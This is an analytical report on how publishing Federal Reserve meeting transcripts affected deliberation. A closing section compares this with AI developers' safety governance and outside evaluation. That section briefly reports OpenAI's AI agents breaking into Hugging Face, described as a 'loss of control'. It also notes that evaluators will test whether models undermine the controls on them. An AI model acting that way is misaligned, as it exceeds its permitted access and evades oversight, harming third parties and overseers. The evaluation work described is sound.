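In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that sets the federal funds rate at 2 per cent plus the inflation rate, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 per cent, plus half the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Members who thought in these terms would quote more numbers and talk mostly about inflation and output. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the rule may have made policy discussions narrower and more technical at all central banks.

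The business cycle affected the meetings. Hansen and colleagues estimate that each member made about 1.6 more statements in the policy discussion during recessions, a bigger change than the average fall of one statement after November 1993. They also plotted the time members spent on several topics and found that it varied with the economy but showed no obvious break in 1993.

The effect of same-day announcements is the hardest to separate from that of publication, because the announcements began only three months after the November 1993 meeting. Once the public learned of a decision within hours, members had a new reason to unite behind it. Hansen and colleagues mention that the Fed may have started to care more about a united public front, but they don't include the announcements in their list of other explanations.

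### What comparing members by experience can remove

The comparison controls for lasting differences between members and for anything that changed everyone's behaviour by the same amount, but not for other changes that affected newcomers and veterans differently at the same time as publication.

A change that affects everyone's count in the same proportion can still alter the gap between newcomers and veterans. If editors cut a fifth of all interjections, a newcomer's count might fall from ten to eight and a veteran's from five to four. The gap would shrink from five to four, although neither had changed how they speak.

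Learning could produce the same pattern. Suppose new members quote six numbers per meeting when they join and ten after four years, while veterans quote ten throughout. Newcomers in 1990 would catch up by the mid-1990s with or without publication. Hansen and colleagues adjust for experience, but they assume each extra year has the same effect, whereas people usually learn a new job fastest at the start. When the researchers dropped each member's first few meetings, the relative rise in newer members' use of numbers in the economic discussion fell only from 48 to 42 per cent. But those meetings cover about six months, and learning could take longer.

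The sample's 920 records also come from only 19 people, so a few unusual newcomers could account for much of the difference.

To check whether the academic appointees had affected the results, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with everyone who served between 1989 and 1997, and the main results barely changed. They then adjusted for how many of a member's colleagues had doctorates, and every published estimate stayed exactly the same. This second adjustment could hardly have made a difference, because the number of colleagues with doctorates is just the committee's total, minus one if the member has a doctorate too. The method already adjusts for everything specific to a meeting, including that total, and for everything permanent about a member, including whether they have a doctorate.

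### A false event in October 1990

Hansen and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether newer members were already changing faster than veterans before 1993. They repeated the comparison using only meetings from January 1988 to October 1993, pretending that publication began in October 1990. If newer members were already changing faster, the test should find a difference around that earlier date too.

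| Change for the less experienced member, relative to the veteran | Real event, 1993 | False event, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers | +48% | +47.5%* |
| Economic discussion: time on data topics | +24% | −17.5%* |
| Economic discussion: similarity to the committee (dot product) | −7% | +3%* |
| Policy discussion: words | +17%* | +54% |
| Policy discussion: statements | −34% | −19%* |
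| Policy discussion: questions | −52% | −24%* |
| Policy discussion: numbers | +78% | −27%* |
| Policy discussion: predicted chance of not dissenting | +3.5% | −0.1%* |
| Influence later in the same meeting (Kullback-Leibler formula) | +7% | +8%* |
| Influence on the next policy discussion (dot product) | +5.5% | −1%* |

*Could be chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The test supports several findings. After the false event, the predicted chance of not dissenting and the influence on the next policy discussion barely changed. Newer members' use of numbers in the policy discussion and their time on data topics moved in the opposite direction from the change after the real event. The number of words they spoke in the policy discussion did rise significantly, but Hansen and colleagues made 31 such estimates, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

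The results for numbers in the economic discussion are much less reassuring, because the false event produced almost the same rise as the real one. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the estimate was not statistically significant, but newer members may already have been catching up with veterans. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 30 per cent to a rise of about 125 per cent. A larger sample of everyone who served in those years gave a rise of 38 per cent, which could also be chance. The test therefore can't rule out an earlier trend in this measure, which the case for better preparation relies on most.

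The scores for influence within a meeting also rose just as much after the false event as after the real one. They had seemed more convincing than the scores across meetings because conformity could not easily explain them. The scores across meetings pass the false-event test, though conformity could account for part of them.

### Changing the members, the dates and the topics

Hansen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with different members, periods and topic models. The last column below covers only measures that depend on the topic model.

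| Change for the less experienced member, relative to the veteran | Main result | Without four who knew early | Nov 1990 to Sept 1996 only | Without July 1993 to July 1994 | 70 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers | +48% | +38% | +51% | +49% | – |
| Economic discussion: similarity (dot product) | −7% | −9% | −6% | −11% | −2%* |
| Policy discussion: statements | −34% | −35% | −30% | −44% | – |
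| Policy discussion: numbers | +78% | +98% | +68% | +31%* | – |
| Policy discussion: predicted chance of not dissenting | +3.5% | +5.6% | +3.5% | +4.9% | +1.3%* |
| Influence on the next policy discussion (dot product) | +5.5% | +5% | +6% | +5% | +6% |

*Could be chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

If the four members who apparently knew early had guarded their words before October 1993, excluding them should make the effects of publication look larger. Excluding them increased the estimated effect on dissent but reduced the effect on the use of numbers in the economic discussion. Hansen and colleagues believe all four found out in 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues report that one of them, Melzer, later testified that he had known since 1989, which would cover the whole period before the change.

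Most results held in a six-year window, which leaves less time for slow trends to build up, although several of the results for influence could then be due to chance. The window still includes the start of same-day announcements. Another test leaves out July 1993 to July 1994, when members were least sure whether future transcripts would be published. Without those months, the estimated rise in newer members' use of numbers in the policy discussion, compared with longer-serving members, fell from 78 to 31 per cent. Much of the rise therefore depended on that one year.

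The committee also held 16 conference calls about monetary policy before the change and 5 after it. Members who had just discussed the economy by telephone might have had less to say at the next meeting. Excluding the meetings that followed such calls did not change the direction of most results, but the fall in newer members' questions could then be due to chance.

The finding on dissent did not hold after the change to 70 topics, the number that fitted the text best. The effect fell by nearly two-thirds, from 3.5 to 1.3 per cent, and could be due to chance, although Hansen and colleagues describe its size as similar. Newer members' move away from the committee's usual topics also became uncertain, because none of the three similarity formulas still showed it at the 5 per cent significance threshold.

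### Why dissent could fall while the average stayed flat

The text-based measure shows no general rise in agreement after 1993. On average, members' predicted probability of not dissenting fell by about one percentage point, which could easily be random variation. If publication had made the whole committee more conformist, that probability should have risen. Members' topics in the policy discussion also became about 9 per cent less alike when similarity was measured by the dot product, while the other two similarity formulas showed no clear change.

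Yet the number of voiced dissents in Meade's record fell by 44 per cent. Both results can be true, partly because they cover different people. The dissent counts include whoever had a vote at the time, while the average follows the 19 people serving in late 1993, whether or not they had a vote. If frequent dissenters left and more agreeable members replaced them, the count would fall even if no individual had changed.

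The two measures also record different things. A member who stops asking for higher interest rates but keeps talking about inflation may have the same predicted chance of dissenting as before. Unlike the counts, the average allows for recessions and economic uncertainty.

The average change in the text-based measure is also imprecise, with a plausible range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3. That is compatible with a modest general fall in dissent, but hardly with one as large as the roughly 5.5-point fall in voiced dissent among voters.

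The flat average makes the comparison by experience harder to interpret. Newer members' predicted chance of dissenting fell by about 3 percentage points relative to veterans'. Newer members may have dissented less, or they may have stayed the same while veterans dissented more. More dissent from veterans would fit the theory that people who are sure of their ability gain by standing out in public.

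When applied directly to Meade's record of dissent, the comparison by experience gave no significant result, although the estimate had the expected sign. Recorded dissents were rare, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. But the text-based measure only predicts that record. If the effect appears in the prediction but not in the record, newer members may have moved to safer topics without agreeing with Greenspan any more often.

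### Newer measures of disagreement

Tsang and Yang (2024), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a language model to recognise how dissenters talk. The model converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares a voting member's sentences with the Chair's, and predicts whether the member voted no. They trained it on 3,950 records from 370 meetings between 1976 and 2018, in which about 7 per cent of votes were against the decision. A member who votes yes but talks like someone who votes no receives a high score for hidden dissent.

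One of their examples is Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, who argued for tighter policy in May 1998 and then voted to leave interest rates unchanged. She knew the transcript would be published, and that did not stop her from objecting aloud.

Tsang and Yang found that hidden dissent tended to increase when inflation rose or unemployment fell. Inflation was lower in 1994–97 than in 1989–92, which should have reduced disagreement, but unemployment was lower too, which should have increased it. Changes in the economy are therefore a less obvious explanation for the drop in Meade's counts.

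Their main findings link hidden dissent to economic conditions and to differences in members' policy preferences and forecasts, and don't include a break in 1993. The University of Texas summary from December 2025 doesn't show whether publication caused the changes either, because the pattern it describes, frequent disagreement with few formal dissents, could have existed both before and after publication.

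Iaryczower and colleagues find a change at 1993, when governors' disagreement fell by about six percentage points more than presidents'. However, they chose that date in advance and did not search the data for the most likely break. They also tested two false dates. With October 1990, the difference went slightly the other way, and with December 1999, it was about half as large as the real one. Both results for the false dates could be due to chance.

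The data cover five chairs, which complicates comparing the years before and after 1993. The gap between the highest and lowest interest rates that members recommended at a meeting averaged 1.72 percentage points under Volcker but only 0.21 under Greenspan. Some of the fall in disagreement may therefore date from Greenspan's arrival in 1987. Comparing governors with presidents removes his effect only if he influenced both groups equally, which is doubtful if his authority grew mainly over the Board.

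They also tried to estimate directly how much members cared about reputation. In their model, members weigh making the right recommendation against looking like unbiased experts. They calculated how often each member would have agreed with the Chair if nobody cared about reputation, and compared this with how often members did agree. Before 1993, reputation made almost no difference to agreement. Afterwards, it made governors agree with the Chair more often and presidents less often.

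The model also gives a more favourable explanation for some of the lost disagreement. Members who want to look unbiased lean less towards the high or low interest rates they usually favour. In the model's estimates, publication made members' recommendations more likely to be correct on average. However, the researchers judged correctness against an economic state they inferred from forecasts and the members' own recommendations.

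These estimates can't independently confirm that publication was the cause. The estimates of how much members value reputation come from differences in their behaviour between the two periods, after allowing for economic conditions, the chair and members' backgrounds. If same-day announcements also changed behaviour, the estimated value of reputation would include that effect. The estimates also suggest that newer members care more about reputation, which supports Hansen and colleagues' use of experience, but this result also depends on the change in 1993. Because the model leaves out extra preparation, it can't test whether publication made members work harder.

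### How strong the evidence is for each finding

The grades below reflect how strongly the evidence suggests that publication caused the changes. Publication may have had an effect even where the grade is weak, because the available comparisons may be too imprecise to detect it.

| Finding | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy discussion became more scripted and less conversational | Well supported | The change was stronger among newer members, and insiders remembered it. Editing could explain missing interjections but not longer speeches. |
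| Reasoning did not collapse | Well supported | Gardner and Woolley found no lasting fall in reasoning terms, although they could have missed a moderate loss. |
| Newer members prepared more, relative to veterans | Moderately supported | They used more numbers in every version of the analysis, but the false event produced a similar rise in the economic discussion. |
| Newer members became more cautious in the policy discussion | Moderately supported | The fall in their statements survived the checks, but the evidence on dissent itself did not survive all of them. |
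| Newer members gained influence over the next meeting's topics | Moderately supported | The false event produced no similar rise, but conformity could explain part of the real one. |
| Governors' disagreement fell more than presidents' | Moderately supported | The difference is clear, but Greenspan's growing authority over the Board could also explain it. |
| Dissent fell across the whole committee because of publication | Weakly supported | The counts fell, but the text-based average did not show more agreement. |
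| The committee became better informed overall | Weakly supported | Influence scores measure shared topics, and influence within meetings rose just as much after the false event. |
| Publication moved debate into pre-meetings | Weakly supported | Private meetings took place, but nobody counted them before and after 1993. |

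## Which parts of a meeting to publish, and when

A committee can publish some parts of a meeting, keep others private, and choose how long to wait before publishing. If publication makes people prepare more but speak less freely, a well-chosen rule might keep most of the preparation without losing much candour. The Bank of England adopted a rule of this kind in 2014 on the advice of Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has argued for something similar there.

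### The Bank of England's two days

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) set UK interest rates by majority vote. Staff used to tape the committee's meetings to check their notes. According to the Bank's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*, they made no transcript and erased each recording once the minutes were published. The Bank confirmed this at a parliamentary hearing in March 2014, where it was pressed to consider keeping full transcripts and releasing them some years later. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, asked Warsh to advise.

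For *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) listened to recordings of Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) meetings and interviewed the members who had served since 2007. He described two very different conversations. On Wednesday afternoon, with a short agenda, members discussed the economy freely, proposing explanations for puzzling data and dropping those that didn't hold up. On Thursday morning, each member explained which interest rate they favoured and why. Warsh called the first day inquiry and the second advocacy, terms he took from the management researchers Garvin and Roberto. People engaged in inquiry share what they know and question their own assumptions, while those engaged in advocacy pick evidence that supports a position they already hold.

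He recommended that the Bank stop recording the Wednesday debate, because members might no longer think aloud if they expected the record to be read. He wanted it to transcribe the Thursday session and publish the transcript after five to ten years, along with the staff briefings that members had received. He thought this would do little harm, since most of the arguing was over by Thursday. To make up for the missing record, he also wanted fuller minutes that set out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave each.

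The Bank adopted the plan and chose an eight-year delay. According to a London School of Economics summary, the rule covers meetings from March 2015 onward and also applies to the staff briefings. The Independent reported that the first transcripts would appear in March 2023.

Warsh advised against extending the rule to the Bank's two other policy committees. One supervises individual banks and insurers, so its discussions are full of confidential information about them. The other, the Financial Policy Committee, looks for threats to the whole financial system. Its members spend much of their time discussing unlikely disasters, most of which will never happen if the members do their job well. Warsh thought publishing those discussions could confuse financial markets without making members more accountable. He suggested the Bank reconsider this in three to five years.

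### The argument for publishing what people prepare

Hansen and colleagues found that FOMC members showed signs of extra preparation mainly in the discussion they could prepare for, and signs of caution mainly in the discussion where they had to improvise. If this is right, a committee could publish the prepared part to encourage hard work and keep the improvised part private to protect candour.

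In the 2014 version of their paper, which Warsh quotes, they urged policymakers to look for ways to organise meetings that would encourage preparation and discourage conformity. Warsh said this idea lay behind some of his recommendations, although he doubted part of their evidence. In his experience, new FOMC members soon settled in. After that, those comfortable breaking with the consensus did so and the others conformed, however long they had served. If he is right, years of experience are a poor guide to how much a member worries about reputation.

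Publishing only the second day should preserve much of the incentive to prepare. A member who has to defend a vote on the record on Thursday will need to have studied the economy, and will probably do most of that work before Wednesday. It is less clear how much the Bank would gain from this incentive, because Warsh found that members already prepared carefully when no transcript existed. He hoped that publication would keep them preparing carefully in quieter economic times.

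### What the published day leaves out

By Warsh's own account, members present evidence selectively on the second day, so publishing only that day's transcript can give readers a performance and leave out the reasons that settled the decision. Suppose a member arrives on Wednesday in favour of raising interest rates, hears a colleague explain why the latest inflation figures are misleading, and votes on Thursday to leave rates alone. Thursday's transcript will contain a confident argument for leaving rates alone, but readers may never learn that the colleague changed the member's mind, or that the decision was close.

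In Swank and colleagues' terms, the first day is an official pre-meeting. It is fairer than Greenspan's private visits to governors because every member can take part. But in their model, if everyone can attend the pre-meeting, the transcribed meeting that follows contains only staged agreement.

MPC members seem less likely than FOMC members to feign agreement. Warsh reported that about half of MPC meetings up to 2014 had produced at least one dissenting vote, and that colleagues had outvoted the governor nine times since 1997. On the FOMC, neither Greenspan nor his successor, Ben Bernanke, ever voted in the minority. MPC members, who prize independence, might instead exaggerate their differences for later readers, which would also make the transcript misleading.

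Fuller minutes help, but readers have to trust them. MPC members agree the text line by line, and there is no recording of the first day to check it against. Acosta and Egesdal's team could measure how closely the Fed's published summaries matched its meetings because the transcripts covered the whole discussion, but nobody could do the same for the Bank's Wednesday debates.

It will also be hard to find out whether the Bank's rule worked, because the Bank erased its earlier recordings. Researchers can compare votes and minutes from before and after March 2015, but not transcripts. The Fed's natural experiment was possible only because staff had secretly kept a record of what members said when they expected privacy.

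A committee could instead keep recording its free debate and seal the record for, say, 30 years. Historians would eventually see the reasoning, and by then few speakers would still have careers to protect. But members would have to believe that the record would stay sealed, and the events of 1993 give them reason to doubt it. Warsh's rule avoids this risk because it leaves no recording to release.

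### What a delay protects

Central banks have chosen quite different delays. The Japanese and European rules below are those that Warsh described in 2014.

| Central bank | Detailed record | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Transcript of the whole meeting, with staff documents | Five to six years |
| Bank of England | Transcript of the decision session, with staff briefings | Eight years |
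| Bank of Japan | Transcript | Ten years |
| European Central Bank | Internal minutes, no transcript | 30 years |

The European Central Bank has also published written accounts of its meetings since 2015. Before then, its president explained each decision at a press conference. An account can describe a disagreement without reproducing anyone's half-formed sentences. It also reveals little about how well each member argued, so members have less reason to prepare than they would if a transcript were published.

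Any of these delays is long enough to protect market-sensitive information, but reputations last much longer. Warsh joined the Fed's Board in 2006, in his mid-thirties, and left in 2011. When the Senate considered him for the chair in 2026, the transcripts of every meeting he had attended as a governor had been public for years under the five-year rule, and even a ten-year delay would have expired.

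A longer delay should still weaken the pressure somewhat, because people usually care less about distant rewards. Suppose a member values a gain in reputation 10 per cent less for each year it is postponed. The gain is then worth 59 per cent of an immediate one after five years, 43 per cent after eight and 35 per cent after ten. But the same discount applies to the embarrassment of having stood alone. On this reasoning, a longer delay reduces the incentives to prepare and to conform by the same proportion, so a committee can't use it to keep one and remove the other.

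Delaying publication also gives readers time to find out who was right, which can remove the reason for echoing an earlier speaker. Warsh noted that British business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, so readers of an eight-year-old transcript will often know what happened next. But a member who fears looking foolish in hindsight may hedge every forecast, or stay with the majority to avoid being wrong alone.

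Warsh wanted members to keep some concern for their reputations. He favoured publishing transcripts after five to ten years partly because many members would still be in public life, or would still care what people thought of them. He also wanted the delay to be long enough for members to change their minds during a business cycle without having their old statements quoted back at them. With an eight-year delay, transcripts appear too late to affect most members' time in office. External members can serve six years at most, so they will have left before their first transcript appears.

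The FOMC evidence cannot show which delay is best, because the Fed has always published its transcripts after about five years. The studies compare that delay with meetings that most members thought would stay private, not with shorter or longer delays. The five-year delay came largely from a legal judgement, and several members had thought three years would be enough.

### The case for keeping the whole record open

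In a history written for the Kansas City Fed, Todd argues that the effort to hide the transcripts caused the Fed far more trouble than anything in them. Critics had suspected that private interests influenced the committee behind closed doors, but Todd writes that the transcripts showed officials doing their jobs. As a regional Reserve Bank, the Kansas City Fed has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check it against the published text.

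Greenspan made a similar argument to his colleagues on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while he was still publicly opposing publication. He said he was growing more comfortable discussing the committee's records openly, because this would bring out the "crucial nature of the give-and-take" in its meetings. The journalist William Greider, who had portrayed the Fed as secretive in a well-known book, had recently told Congress that a delayed release would teach the public about the real choices in economic policy.

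This benefit depends on publishing the part of the meeting that Warsh would leave unrecorded. Prepared statements can show that each member had respectable reasons for a vote, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody had pressed the committee to reach that decision, because any pressure would have come earlier.

Todd also mentions occasional suggestions that the Fed shorten the delay. He observes that the committee adopted its policies on transcripts and post-meeting statements together in 1995. The statements have since become longer, and press conferences now accompany them, but the transcripts still come out on the original schedule. He does not recommend a change. The comparison could also support keeping the delay, since a public that learns more on the day of a decision may have less need of an early transcript. Proposals for a shorter delay predate the transcripts. In 1975 Governor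 Jeffrey Bucher cast the only dissenting vote when the committee refused a congressman's request for records, and he said it should cut the delay on its memoranda to one year.

### The argument over the Fed's tapes in 2026

Warsh argued for changing the Fed's rule in a 2023 interview for a book due out in early 2027. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate*, which described the interview in May 2026, reports that he said policymakers "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight" and so hedge when they are being recorded. He proposed that the FOMC record and publish only a final round in which members explain their votes. Before that round, he wanted a "family fight" in front of the whole committee, because much of the fiercest argument now takes place in smaller groups.

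His proposal does not fit the evidence from the 1990s very well. In London, free debate came before the prepared statements, but at Greenspan's Fed it came after them. Publicity seems to have improved preparation for the FOMC's economic discussion, so the committee could lose that benefit if it stopped recording it. Continuing to publish the policy discussion would then preserve the publicity that seems to have encouraged conformity.

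Warsh could answer that publication made the economic discussion so scripted, and that members would start debating again once the recorder was off. Meyer's memoir gives this some support. The policy discussion may also have become more scripted since the 1990s, in which case publishing it would now do less harm. Even so, the proposal would make the Fed less open, whereas the same split made the Bank of England more open.

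Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chairman who helped work out how to handle the transcripts as a staff member in 1993, partly agreed with Warsh. "Did it impede discussion? Yes, to some extent," he told Reuters. But he said members also prepared more once they began to rely on written statements. He added that recent chairs had also reduced spontaneity by hearing members' views before the meeting. If he is right, ending the recordings may achieve little while the Chair keeps canvassing colleagues in advance. A chair who wants livelier meetings could cut back those conversations first and leave the transcripts alone. Kohn also pointed out that staff use the recordings to write the minutes, which would have to make up for a missing transcript.

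Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with Congress, warned that people would become suspicious as soon as they learned the committee was turning off the tape. President Trump was seeking more influence over the Fed at the time, so the public had more reason than usual to want a record of how the Fed made its decisions.

Ellen Meade's view carries particular weight because her research with Stasavage is the best-known evidence that publication suppressed dissent. In May 2026 she discussed Warsh's review with Kathleen Hays, who published the interview as *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*. Meade thought the FOMC could adopt the Bank's split but was not sure it needed to. When she left the Fed in 2021, members rarely interrupted one another, but they often had distinct points of view and kept talking over coffee. She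 thought people could debate with prepared statements. She would not shorten the five-year delay, because she thought members should not worry that someone will read their words right away.

Meade also described a difference in accountability that weakens the case for copying London. MPC members answer individually to Parliament, so a transcript of each member's reasons serves a clear purpose. The FOMC answers to Congress as a body, and its post-meeting statement already names any dissenters and briefly explains their reasons. She expected that Warsh would have to consult Congress and get at least a show of hands from the committee to change the rule.

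As of November 2026, Warsh does not appear to have announced any change to the transcripts, and the five-year rule seems to remain in force. He has made other changes first. AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026) reported that the statement after his first meeting as chair, in June, was 132 words long, down from 341 in April. He also set up a task force on communications to consider the Fed's published forecasts and press conferences. In October he announced that one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 would cover long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates, according to NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027*.

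The strategy meetings could provide some evidence on his proposal. Like the Bank's first day, they will give members time to argue without having to set an interest rate. If members debate freely while the Fed keeps taping, recording is probably not the main obstacle to doing so. Under the present rule, the public could read the 2027 discussion in about 2033. If the committee stops taping, researchers will have no transcript to judge whether the debate improved.

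## How far the Fed's experience applies to AI developers

The FOMC meets on fixed dates, takes a vote and keeps a single record of what each member said. AI developers have a less orderly way of deciding whether a model is safe to release. At OpenAI, an internal group gives advice and an executive decides, and staff also discuss their work in documents and chat messages. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI agreed to open some of its safety work to outsiders. They will mostly see test results and safety documents, and little of the discussion behind a decision.

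### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff write a report on what a model can do. If the model can do something dangerous enough, they write a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads these reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

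OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any decision the group itself has to make. A board committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

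OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's "decision and reasoning". Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and for major releases OpenAI publishes its reasons, sometimes with redactions. But the framework does not provide for a vote, a list of who disagreed or a record of what each member said. The resulting record is probably closer to the Fed's summaries after 1976, which referred to "a number of members", than to a transcript. The public version of the framework did not even name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article published the day that version was released.

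These arrangements are changing. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

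OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewers' conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear whether the group considers every decision or only some.

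Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version adopted in 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether to release it. They worked from a written report, and for high-stakes decisions they expected to ask staff and outside experts for comments first. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025.

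In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy with new measures to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. It now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. Outside reviewers can read a report with few or no redactions and publicly assess the company's "reasoning, analysis, and decision-making", according to a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. This is closer to a review of deliberation than anything in OpenAI's framework. But the reviewers receive a finished report, so they can judge whether its argument holds up but will learn who objected to it only if someone chose to include that.

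Anthropic also keeps a public history of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has had the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company has also given employees more ways to report possible breaches. There is no mention in the history of a record of dissent. A system for reporting breaches is a poor substitute for such a record, because an employee who thinks a release is unwise but within the rules may have no breach to report.

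### What the invited evaluators can see

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

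On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people work at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

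All four will study models, tests and safeguards, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Transluce will probably get the closest look at the decisions themselves. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and will be allowed to read safety case documentation. A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 and should include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will send its complete findings to the board's safety committee, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment from OpenAI but needs the company's agreement for further access.

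Conversations with staff are more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

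Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that OpenAI had kept too much control over the assessments. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism with some caution. But Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

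The lack of access to Slack messages matters most for studying deliberation. A researcher who doubts a safety test may tell a colleague on Slack long before anyone writes the safety case, and the final document may never mention the doubt.

### What auditors and courts can see

OpenAI also presents these assessments as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls".

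An auditor checking controls needs to know whether a required review took place and who approved the result, but not necessarily who argued against it. A board committee can ask for more. OpenAI's can already require reports and information from executives, so it could request the notes of a disputed decision if anyone had kept them.

Most of the new laws started from companies' written descriptions of their own procedures. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and these have served as a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match the Californian and European rules. Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. Those audits will reveal how people argued only if the auditors examine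 internal messages and meeting notes as well as policies and test results.

Anthropic's 2024 check of its own compliance shows what an audit limited to procedures tends to find. The company had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. These findings are useful, but readers can't tell from them how much the staff disagreed.

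Courts can force companies to disclose much more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Lawyers trying to prove a claim about a company's culture will look for what managers and employees said to one another. In American civil cases each side can usually demand relevant emails, chat messages and notes from the other, except for confidential legal advice.

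California and Delaware officials have another reason to ask how OpenAI reached its decisions. When they allowed the company to restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). To check compliance, officials have to find out why the directors made a decision, since a release made for profit and one made for the mission may look identical from outside.

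OpenAI has invited outsiders to see its test results and documents, but a hostile lawyer may be the first outsider to read its internal arguments.

### Seven differences from the FOMC

The last two columns of this table show how each difference from the Fed should change the effect of outside readers. These are judgements based on the theories and evidence about the FOMC, since nobody has measured these effects at an AI developer.

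| | FOMC | AI developer | Extra preparation | Pressure to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | The public | Confidential experts, or lawyers in a dispute | Stronger with experts | Weaker with experts, stronger with lawyers |
| How soon | After five to six years | Within weeks or months | Stronger | Stronger |
| Whether speakers have names | Always | Often not in the formal record | Weaker | Weaker |
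| What a speaker risks | Reputation | Job, share value, a part in a lawsuit | Could go either way | Mostly stronger |
| How far one person dominates | The Chair leads but needs votes | The chief executive can overrule everyone below the board | Weaker | Stronger, even without outside readers |
| What the group does | Decides | Advises | Weaker | Weaker |
| What is already in writing | Staff papers and prepared remarks | Reports, documents and chat | Smaller change | Smaller change |

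The differences in the two rows about power affect people's willingness to disagree in opposite ways. An adviser who can be replaced after a year has good reason not to annoy the executive who makes the appointments, whereas Greenspan, for all his authority, could not dismiss a colleague who voted against him. But a group that only gives advice has less need to look united, because the executive takes responsibility for the decision. And if deference to the chief executive already keeps people quiet, the prospect of outside readers may suppress little further disagreement.

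Readers' expertise could make a large difference. In the earlier example of two committee members, echoing the first speaker gave an advantage of 27 points of reputation if readers could never tell who was right, and no advantage if they always could. If readers can tell half the time, the advantage falls by half, to about 13 points.

An experienced evaluator might be able to judge a dispute over whether a test underestimated a model, because the evaluator could run a better test. A newspaper reader would see only that OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether a model was dangerous. So an expert who reads the record in confidence may admire a well-argued objection that would cause a scandal if it were published.

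Even experts will find some of the most important questions hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that one of its models had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this uncertain, an evaluator may fall back on counting how many people agreed.

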